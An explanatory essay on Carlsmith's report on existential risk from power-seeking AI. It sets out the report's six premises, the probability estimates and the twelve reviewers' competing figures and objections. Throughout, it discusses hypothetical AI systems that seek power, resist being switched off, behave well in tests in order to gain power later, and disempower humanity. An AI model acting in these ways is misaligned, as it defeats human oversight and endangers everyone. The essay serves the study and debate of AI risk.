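He begins with the comparison between people and other animals, which he finds suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. He worries that AI, unlike other dangerous technology, could try to spread and could outthink the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't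 work against the people cleaning it up.

### Planning systems and power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

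AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. A thermostat doesn't plan. A language model that can write a good business plan on request counts as a planner only if it chooses its outputs to promote some objective. As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and whether it would use that prediction in its plans.

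He deliberately set the bar for capability below AGI and superintelligence. A system that excels at only a few powerful tasks could meet it, and some systems that do would not be very threatening. The lower bar makes it more likely that people can build APS systems by 2070, but less likely that those systems could overpower everyone.

He defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour caused by a problem with a system's objectives rather than its competence. When an employee gives a bad presentation, the problem is competence, but when an employee steals from the company, the problem is the employee's objectives. Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Suppose engineers want an AI system to send electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during storms. People may suffer, but the system isn't trying to acquire computers or stop engineers from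 taking back the grid.

The argument concerns misaligned power-seeking, which Carlsmith abbreviates to "PS". A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it actually receives. Practical PS-alignment is easier to achieve because operators can control a system's circumstances as well as its goals. For example, a homeowner can safely hire a contractor who wants her money, as long as she keeps him away from her bank account and the law punishes theft. But her safety depends on his abilities, and these safeguards may fail if he is an excellent hacker.

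Instrumental convergence connects the two kinds of failure. Carlsmith argues that if an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of flawed objectives, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs, because power helps with most objectives. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, for example if training produces systems that never consider plans for seizing power.

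One objection is that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much they would have to give up for it. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world. The teams learned to seize and lock up blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. The trainers had done nothing to discourage this, so the experiment is evidence that AI systems can discover that resources are useful, but not that they would seize them against their developers' efforts. Carlsmith named this part of the argument as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead, and he later made further concessions about it.

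### The six premises

Carlsmith gives each credence after the first on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. The last column is the product of the credences up to and including that row.

| By 2070: | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
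| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that would not be but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

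#### Feasibility and incentives

Carlsmith spent little time on premise 1 and relied mostly on other people's forecasts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had built a model, based on the human brain and on trends in machine learning, in which "transformative" AI had a more than 65 percent chance of arriving by 2070. The median forecast on the public site Metaculus was a 54 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Expert opinion was harder to use because it varied with the question. In one survey, AI experts were asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, and the median answer was above 30 or above 50 percent, depending on the wording. For the full automation of labour by the same date, it was 3 or 10 percent. Carlsmith gave these figures little weight, but thought that anyone below about 10 percent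 on premise 1 would be "weirdly confident".

Under premise 2, Carlsmith considers Drexler's alternative, in which a large collection of specialised services does the work and no APS system is needed. He gives three reasons to expect APS systems anyway. Planning is useful for running companies, designing experiments and most other complicated jobs. Training a general planner and then adapting it may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks. And planning may appear in a sophisticated system even if nobody wanted it. He counts all three as incentives, in the same sense that manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables if those are the cheapest, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

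His definition also lets a collection of services count as an APS system. A company might, for example, replace its chief executive with several AI systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they plan how to make the company rich, though no single system is trying to do so. Specialisation alone therefore doesn't avoid the argument, though it leaves places where a person can check the work. Carlsmith expects pressure to remove those people as they begin to slow the process down.

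The 20 percent he leaves for premise 2 being false comes mainly from doubts about whether difficult tasks require planning. People often infer that a machine will need the same ability humans use for a task, and he thinks this reasoning has a poor record. Driving seemed to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of the time had little. He would find it a substantial comfort if APS systems turned out not to be especially useful.

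#### The difficulty of alignment

Premise 3 is that building safe APS systems is much harder than building unsafe ones that somebody would want to use. It can be true even if people know how to build safe ones. Garfinkel had objected to arguments that infer that the actual design is dangerous from the fact that most possible designs are. Carlsmith avoids that inference by comparing how hard the designs are to build and which of them people would want to deploy.

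Carlsmith sees two main obstacles to giving a system the right objectives. The first is that developers often reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The second obstacle would remain even with a perfect reward, because training selects systems for how they behave and doesn't directly set their goals. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Garfinkel had called this mesa-optimization problem tenuous, but Carlsmith makes it central.

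Carlsmith gives reasons why making AI safe may differ from the hard safety problems engineers routinely solve. Developers train machine learning systems without understanding in detail how they work. A serious mistake might also spread like an engineered virus, whereas the damage from a collapsed bridge stays in one place. And a system with bad objectives may have reason to pass its tests. As an example, he quotes a case in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, Ofria measured the organism's reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, and some still passed the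 test.

Those organisms were shaped by selection and had no strategy, so the case supports a narrower point than the treacherous turn, namely that tests can select for behavior that passes the test.

Carlsmith still gave premise 3 only 40 percent. He expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but he found practical PS-alignment much harder to judge. Strong selection against visible power-seeking in training might help a lot, especially if operators kept good control over what a system could do afterwards. Deception requires a system that cares about the future, expects to gain from deployment and avoids detection by people who are looking for it. Without successful deception, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems. The premise also fails if unsafe systems are easy to build but nobody wants to deploy them.

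#### Deployment

Carlsmith doesn't expect companies to deploy obviously misaligned systems, because a house-cleaning robot that might kill the cat, for example, would not sell. He is concerned about misaligned systems that are very useful and behave well in tests, a situation that resembles the "unhappy valley" Garfinkel had described.

He illustrates the temptation with an imaginary species of chimpanzee engineered to be much cleverer than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines and plan military campaigns in exchange for food and entertainment, but they would take power if that got them more. If a pandemic began and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, it would be hard to leave them in their cages. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it. As people used the chimpanzees in more places, the chimpanzees would get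 more chances to stop cooperating.

The number of developers also matters, because a dangerous system could be deployed even if only some of them were careless. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5 percent chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent. Shared safety standards would make the developers' choices less independent and could lower that figure. Carlsmith expected developers to vary widely in caution, and he was pessimistic about international coordination.

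The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is a total across all incidents, so it could come from many smaller accidents. His 65 percent is higher than his figure for premise 3 because it already assumes that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people have strong reasons to use. The remaining 35 percent covers cases where people respond well to earlier, smaller failures, or where the systems are too limited to do so much harm. He also thought that market pressure, regulation and self-interest would all make mistakes of this size less likely.

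#### Correction and catastrophe

Premise 5 requires people to fail to stop the damage. A warning shot is a smaller failure that alerts people to a danger before a larger one occurs, and Carlsmith expected a good number of them. He quoted Garfinkel's view that, if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, but thought it too optimistic to rely on this. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick remedy may hide it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts at power will fail, so warnings might become rarer while the danger grew. Some developers might also see the warnings and continue anyway. In the case of climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus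 in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem when he wrote.

But he also lists many things that could stop a misaligned system. It would need money, computing power and perhaps human labour, and it might have to hide a laboratory or a factory from the authorities. It would also face the defences of its time, which other AI systems might strengthen. Serious incidents could lead to recalls, regulation or even international bans. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents, probably more than they should have.

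He settled on 40 percent. He sees "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of everyone, though a world that had already let that damage happen would be poorly placed to prevent the disempowerment.

Premise 6 could be false if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future, perhaps because every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to value the same things. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence works that way. If programmers build a machine to lose at chess, he says, making it cleverer won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He doesn't claim that people have a permanent right to rule over machines, some of which might deserve moral concern. He accepts that sharing power with AI may even turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it deliberately. He gives the premise a probability of 95 percent and admits he hasn't thought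 about it very much.

### The 5 percent and its range

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith's figures also imply a chance of about 14 percent that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 in the way he describes. If APS systems become feasible by then, the implied chance of catastrophe by this route is about 8 percent. A reader who disagrees only with his timelines can multiply the 8 percent by their own probability for premise 1.

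When he put in low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Estimates don't have to be extreme to produce a range that wide. To illustrate with figures that are not his, credences of 50, 65, 25, 50, 25 and 95 percent multiply to about 1 percent, while 90, 95, 80, 85, 75 and 95 percent multiply to about 41 percent. He had put his reasons in writing, as the Oxford researchers wanted, but his central estimate still moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day.

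Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers on the premises before he looked at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent overall. He then decided his number for premise 4 was too low and raised the total to about 4 percent. He differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies, but he called the gap tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

Carlsmith regarded the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, a dangerous system might escape from a laboratory even if nobody found it attractive to deploy. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for these cases. The estimate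 excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want.

That makes the product a lower bound only if the six credences are right. If they are too high, the true risk could be below 5 percent even with the missing cases added. He had two general reasons to suspect that they were too high. The story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that stories of that kind usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both in his numbers. (He discussed several ways that multiplying might mislead, too, and reworded the argument to check for them.)

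In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He didn't say which premises had changed, and the text still has the six original credences, which multiply to 5 percent. Complete certainty about either premise 1 or premise 4 would raise the total only to 7.9 percent. Changing a single premise could double the total only if premise 3 or premise 5 rose from 40 to about 78 percent. Smaller increases in several premises could also bring the total to 10 percent, for example with credences of 74, 91, 46, 74, 46 and 95 percent.

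A revised total without revised premises doesn't show whether someone now thinks alignment is twice as likely to be hard, which is a change of mind about a technical question, or has become slightly more worried about everything, which may only be a change of mood. Separate premises were meant to let readers tell such cases apart.

Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length. He announced the result in March 2023, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, and it became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by the philosophers Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Its overall estimate is again more than 10 percent. In the conclusion, he compares AI development to building a second advanced species, a phrase close to Ngo's name for the argument.

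### How much of the Oxford critique it answers

Carlsmith distinguishes five things people mean by a dramatic takeoff: fast progress, discontinuous progress, one group getting far ahead of everyone else, explosive growth produced by AI doing AI research, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. Some of these can happen without others, and he assumes none of them.

Takeoff speed still affects Carlsmith's numbers. He says that premise 5 is less certain if progress is slow, so his 40 percent has to average over fast and slow cases. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance, and gives premise 5 a probability of 70 percent if it happens and 32.5 percent if it doesn't, which averages to 40 percent. If she then rules out a fast takeoff and keeps her other credences, premise 5 falls to 32.5 percent and the total falls from 5.1 to 4.2 percent. Most of the risk remains on these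 invented figures, but Carlsmith doesn't give his own breakdown, so nobody can tell how much of his 5 percent would remain.

Carlsmith's argument does not require a single agent. Many misaligned systems could compete with one another and still leave people with no power. He also does not assume an agent that maximizes a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. An APS system need not plan all the time or have simple, permanent or long-term objectives. This removes much of what made the paperclip machine seem unlike real AI, though he concedes that longer-term objectives make a system more dangerous.

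Garfinkel had also complained about vague concepts, and Carlsmith only partly fixes this problem. He defines his terms and works through doubtful cases, such as whether a program that plays the video game StarCraft really plans. But he admits that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Two readers could both give premise 3 a credence of 40 percent and mean different things by "much harder" or "superficially attractive".

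The report's notes show that the Oxford critics influenced it. Carlsmith wrote that he wanted to respond to objections people had raised since the early work, and he cites Drexler and Garfinkel among the sources. Garfinkel commented on the project at an earlier stage, and Carlsmith credits him in more than a dozen notes. The case against expecting APS systems draws heavily on a list in an unpublished document by Garfinkel, who had complained that too many people's reasons were in private documents.

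This is good evidence that the critics shaped the argument, but weaker evidence that they prompted him to write it. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk and had several people making long-range forecasts about AI, so it had its own reasons to want an estimate. Ngo had also produced a list of premises the year before. Some of what Garfinkel asked for is still missing, including the careful studies of human evolution and of principal-agent problems.

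Carlsmith disagreed with the critics about how much the arguments had changed. He cites Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo as having suggested a shift or drift, and says he sees some of this "in some places". But for him and various others he knew, the basic idea had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were flawed, they might by default have reasons to disempower people. He had never thought of a sudden or concentrated takeoff as essential to this idea.

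Carlsmith's statement is hard to dispute as a report of his own reasons, but Adamczewski was comparing published arguments, and Bostrom's relied heavily on a discontinuity. Carlsmith could have held the same view for years while the published arguments changed. His statement is also so general that it would fit almost any version of the case, including versions that differ on how the catastrophe happens and how likely it is. The six credences are better for tracking changes in the argument, because if he or anyone else later gives up one of the premises, readers can work out how far the total should fall.

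## Twelve reviewers put their own numbers on the premises, 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy sent Carlsmith's April 2021 draft to outside readers and asked each to put a probability on every premise. Carlsmith released the answers that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and added one more review in October 2022 and another in July 2023. Twelve reviewers let him publish their answers, two of them anonymously, and an academic economist declined.

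Four of the reviewers were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares ran MIRI, Neel Nanda was an AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo made forecasts about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the debate than others. Two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The twelfth was Garfinkel. In his reply to the review, Carlsmith called Garfinkel's earlier work on AI risk arguments "an important inspiration". This is more direct evidence that the Oxford critics helped to prompt Carlsmith's report than the notes in the report itself. The figures are the reviewers' opinions from 2021 and 2022 (Levinstein's may be slightly later), and some reviewers may have changed their minds since.

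In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reader asked why the list had so few mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith answered that Open Philanthropy had approached some people because it expected them to disagree with him, in either direction, and others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few reviewers came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. An average of estimates from a group chosen this way means little. The twelve totals have a median of about 3 percent and a mean of about 17 percent, and most of the mean comes from Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates.

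The form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for numbers because even rough ones are more informative than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". It explained them with the example of a person who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10 percent chance of becoming the next president, and so would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if West takes office.

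Reviewers gave their numbers after reading Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner (2021), in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4, and four reviewers gave premise 2 the same 80 percent as Carlsmith. Their agreement with him is weaker evidence than Shah's, because Shah had written down his own numbers first.

### The numbers

All figures are percentages, and each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. A dash means that the reviewer gave no separate figure.

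| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | 95 | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
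| **Carlsmith** | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

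Soares used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. His figure for alignment difficulty is conditional only on premise 1, and his last figure covers everything from deployment to catastrophe.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, but they disagree about almost every premise. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to be feasible by 2070, but his other figures imply a 17 percent chance of catastrophe if they are, about twice what Carlsmith's imply. The engineer was nearly sure that APS systems would be feasible, and the engineer's other figures imply only a 2.5 percent chance of catastrophe if they are. If a laboratory built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace would therefore have to raise his estimate far more than the engineer would.

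### Splitting a disagreement by premise

Each person's total is the product of their credences in the premises, so the ratio between two people's totals is the product of their ratios on each premise. The table below shows Carlsmith's credences divided by Garfinkel's and by Thorstad's, so a number above 1 means Carlsmith was more worried.

| Premise | Carlsmith ÷ Garfinkel | Carlsmith ÷ Thorstad |
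|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| 2. Incentives | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 2.7 | 400 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 1.3 | 80 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| Product | 12.7 | about 233,000 |

Carlsmith's product is about 5.1 percent and Garfinkel's is about 0.4 percent. Garfinkel named premise 3 as the most important disagreement, and it does contribute more to the gap than any other premise. If he adopted Carlsmith's figures for premises 1 and 3 and kept the rest of his own, his total would rise to 2.3 percent. The smaller differences on premises 4, 5 and 6, each a factor of about 1.3, multiply to 2.2, so together they matter as much as the disagreement over timelines.

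Nearly all of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which together contribute a factor of 32,000. With Carlsmith's figures for those two, Thorstad's total would be 0.7 percent, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's. Thorstad was slightly more worried than Carlsmith about premises 1 and 6.

One commenter laughed at Thorstad's total. Another replied that very low credences are fine in principle, because anyone who considers millions of possibilities has to give most of them a tiny probability. That reasoning applies to a lottery ticket, but premise 3 is a single yes-or-no claim, and the other reviewers who gave a figure for it chose between 15 and 95 percent. A credence of 0.1 percent is well calibrated only if about one in a thousand claims like it turns out to be true. In the published summary of his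 objections, Thorstad asks for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and more clarity about planning. The lack of a good argument for a claim is a reason not to believe it, but someone who is nearly certain the claim is false needs a separate argument for that.

### Timelines and incentives

Wallace, Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner all expected APS systems to take longer than Carlsmith did. Aschenbrenner thought the long-range planning Carlsmith described would be much harder to build than a language model with human-level ability. He therefore expected people to have many other powerful AI tools, and years of experience with them, before the first APS system. This made him more hopeful about alignment and correction.

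Kokotajlo disagreed in the other direction. His 77 percent for premise 1, which covers the period to 2070, is not far above Carlsmith's 65 percent, but they differed much more about earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, and in the comments he worked out that Carlsmith gave them about a 20 percent chance of arriving by then. Kokotajlo had argued that larger models were improving predictably and gaining new abilities, and that spending on computing power was rising fast, so he thought a trillion times more computing power would very probably be enough. Carlsmith accepted that the trends might continue but was less sure that they would lead to systems that plan strategically. Kokotajlo said that the gap between 20 and 50 percent hardly mattered for decisions. Carlsmith thought it might well matter, especially if the danger is greater when AI arrives early.

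Premise 2 drew less dispute. Thorstad gave it the lowest probability, 20 percent, and wanted Carlsmith to explain more clearly what agentic planning is and how broad a system's strategic awareness has to be. A reviewer who reads those terms strictly will see fewer reasons to build such a system, since systems that don't fully meet them would do many of the same jobs.

### Whether flawed systems would seek power

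Garfinkel found Carlsmith's chapter on alignment the least convincing part of the report. He accepted that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best way to pursue them includes taking power. But he saw no reason to believe Carlsmith's empirical version of the claim, which is about real planning systems with flawed objectives.

Garfinkel offered a counterexample in which a system is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Its trainers want it never to harm people and never to walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything resembling violence in many situations, but they can train it to avoid only one fire exit, because the training building has only one. In a new building, the system remains peaceful but sometimes uses the fire exits.

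Carlsmith found the example useful and admitted that he needed to be clearer. He suspected that power-seeking is more closely tied to goals about outcomes than to rules about how to behave. One of his main sources of optimism was that developers might be able to train a simple aversion to power, but he wasn't sure whether it would survive as systems became more capable. A system that has learned not to murder people might freeze them instead, and developers can't forbid every form of power, because they want systems to keep running and to learn new things.

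In another of Garfinkel's examples, a toy car either starts its engine or leaves it off, then makes five choices about how to change its speed. If each choice has three options, there are 243 possible trips with the engine on and one with it off, so almost any goal picked at random favours starting the engine. With 100 options per choice, there are 10 billion trips with the engine on. Yet a trainer can teach the car to leave the engine off just as easily in both cases. As in Garfinkel's aeroplane window example, we can't tell what training will produce by counting the possibilities.

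But the car doesn't plan, and Garfinkel agreed that planning might make a difference. He imagined a Bond villain who had to learn world domination by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Someone would notice the failed attempts. A system that rehearses inside its own model of the world, though, could make its mistakes unseen. Carlsmith thought this was close to the real danger. He worried less that trainers would reward visibly terrible behaviour than that they would reward a system for behaving well when it was doing so to gain power later. He conceded that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel a lot better if he knew that it could not happen.

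The reviewers also disagreed about whether human behaviour is evidence that AI systems will seek power. Garfinkel recalled high estimates of violent death in prehistory, which imply that people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about a quarter of a murder each. He argued that evolution often rewarded violence, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for murder and could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. He therefore gave little weight to the fact that people seek power. Levinstein argued that people are not especially power-seeking anyway. Garfinkel gave the example of a couch potato, who plans and understands power but mostly plays video games. Carlsmith repeated that people take power when it is easy enough to get, and added that the hard task is building an AI system that is as unambitious as the couch potato but better than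 any human at science, hacking and persuasion.

Garfinkel put the remaining question in terms of clothes. Aeroplanes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but trousers do not explode unless somebody fills the pockets with gunpowder. He thought it still open whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a crashing plane or exploding trousers. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said that if instrumental convergence is false, "things are really looking up". His 40 percent and Garfinkel's 15 largely reflect different answers to this question. (Thorstad has continued to press it, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he argues that no leading defence establishes the thesis in a strong enough form.)

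Wallace objected to premise 3 because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems without understanding how their goals work, and he doubted that anyone would teach goals by a method as crude as feeding in training data. If he was right, people would have the knowledge needed for alignment by the time they could build the systems. The same belief would also be a reason to expect a long wait for APS systems, which fits the 10 percent he gave premise 1.

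In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave this premise 95 percent without assuming that alignment is extraordinarily hard. His concern was a lack of time. The first team to build a sufficiently capable system would have to align it before somebody else deployed one, and he expected that period to be short and chaotic. He also thought that developers under enough pressure would deploy a system that looked bad. If a system drew up plans to kill everyone, they might retrain it until it stopped producing such plans, which would hide the problem. Carlsmith expected a company to react much more strongly if its system had planned mass murder. He also expected years of useful work on systems close enough to the dangerous ones to provide real evidence. Soares would give humanity much better odds if the dangerous systems arrived after 2070, so part of his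 pessimism about alignment comes from expecting them sooner.

### Whether people could stop the damage

Tarsney was somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith that people would avoid failures costing a trillion dollars, and gave premise 4 a probability of 40 percent. The anonymous engineer gave it 10 percent, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent failures that large. The engineer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system.

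Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figure for premise 4 but thought that people would usually stop things from getting worse. He gave the example of China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and goals he considered very misaligned, but is kept in check by competition with other countries. He expected the same of misaligned AI, since an APS system would appear in a world already full of other advanced systems, some of them built to defend computer networks. Governments could also stop shipments of chips or destroy data centres. He thought a takeover would require either an extremely fast takeoff or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years, so the more general case that Carlsmith had tried to make was not enough.

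Carlsmith replied, as he had in his report, that people can lose even if no single system wins. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximize clicks on a different website, in a world where people could no longer compete with any of them. The systems would not have to conspire either, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

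This answers the claim that having many powerful systems makes the world safe, but not Aschenbrenner's narrower claim that people would have good enough tools to defend themselves. Carlsmith thought such defences would be a temporary fix at best, and Aschenbrenner had more faith in them. Carlsmith put premise 5 at 40 percent and Aschenbrenner put it at 20, a smaller gap than their arguments might suggest.

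Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned systems and to the advantages people have besides intelligence. He also wanted Carlsmith to discuss people handing over power voluntarily, which could increase the danger. Despite his objections to the argument, his 50 percent for premise 5 is higher than Carlsmith's, and his overall estimate is more than double. Thorstad doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent and gave premise 5 a probability of half a percent.

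Kokotajlo gave it 95 percent. He thought a lot of optimism relied on warning shots, that there were many ways suitable ones could fail to occur, and that civilisation would respond badly to any that did. Soares thought only a narrow range of systems could do enormous damage and still leave people able to recover. Aschenbrenner had imagined a frightening incident leading to a worldwide moratorium. In his reply, Carlsmith conceded a point similar to Soares's, that the system would have to be capable enough to frighten every government into giving up a profitable technology, but not capable enough to succeed.

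### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Aschenbrenner roughly halved Carlsmith's figure for premise 6. He expected people to fight an AI with terrible goals and to allow a takeover only by one that was slightly misaligned, such as a system that maximizes economic output and neglects opera. He compared such a takeover to a victory for a political party one dislikes. He also thought that an AI might have better values than people, since evolution is a crude process and still produced human morality. Carlsmith answered that economic output and welfare might diverge if a powerful system pushed output to the limit, and that a system trained to maximize clicks would have no reason to acquire anything like human morality.

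Garfinkel, who gave 75 percent, imagined AI rulers resembling a benign dictator, good in most respects but unwilling to give up power. He also pointed out that people might mistreat AI systems, in which case losing control by accident could be morally better than keeping it. Tarsney similarly objected that people might turn out to have been wrong not to empower the systems.

### Whether they were answering the same questions

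Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but he was still not sure exactly what some of the premises meant. He asked whether "permanent disempowerment", the outcome the report tries to predict, covered a world run by computer emulations of human brains, as in a book by Hanson. Carlsmith said it would depend on whether the emulations counted as human and on how far people had intended the change.

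Garfinkel also had trouble keeping premises 4 and 5 apart. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a pandemic, a financial crash or a policy that slowed growth, and some of these would be much more alarming than others, so he would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated disempowerment directly. Other reviewers seem to have drawn the line between the premises in different places. The engineer counted warning shots against premise 4 and then gave premise 5 a probability of 90 percent, while Aschenbrenner counted people's ability to respond against premise 5. Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots. Two reviewers can therefore agree about what is likely to happen and still give different figures for premise 4, because they counted the same consideration under different premises.

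Aschenbrenner's figures contain a similar problem. For premise 5, he mostly left out disempowerment milder than catastrophe. The product is sound if his 50 percent for premise 6 reflects only the possibility that AI has better values, but if it also allows for mild misalignment, he has subtracted the same cases twice. With Carlsmith's 95 percent for premise 6, his total would be about 1 percent.

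Garfinkel and Carlsmith both put premise 2 at 80 percent, so it contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the gap between their overall estimates. But they meant different things by "planning". Garfinkel's test was whether a system can improve its decisions by thinking for longer, without learning from new experience. AlphaGo passes when it searches through possible moves, but not when its network plays without searching. Carlsmith also counted a system that models the effects of its actions in a single pass and chooses accordingly. He cared about planning because it lets a system notice that power would be useful, and he didn't think this required the system to improve with more time. After several exchanges in the comments, they had given the two ideas separate names, but they had not gone back to ask whether premise 2 would get 80 percent under both definitions.

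Instead of the definition of an APS system, Soares used his own idea of an AI worth worrying about, one that could reason long and deeply enough to design something like lethal nanomachines. He and Carlsmith both thought the two ideas were close enough. The computer scientist's review is ambiguous about premise 1, where the figure could be above 99 percent or above 0.99 percent. The same reviewer's figure for premise 6 implies that permanent disempowerment would almost never be an existential catastrophe, and the summary flags this figure as a possible misreading. If the reviewer in fact agreed with Carlsmith about premise 6, the ceiling on the reviewer's total would rise from 0.001 percent to nearly half a percent.

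Not all the reviewers got their overall figure by multiplying their credences. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 because he distrusted the method. Soares and Lifland raised versions of the same objection. (Open Philanthropy later funded a very similar survey of superforecasters, with an added question about this.) Garfinkel did multiply and got 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought breaking the argument into so many steps might have lowered his answer, even if the argument does need them all.

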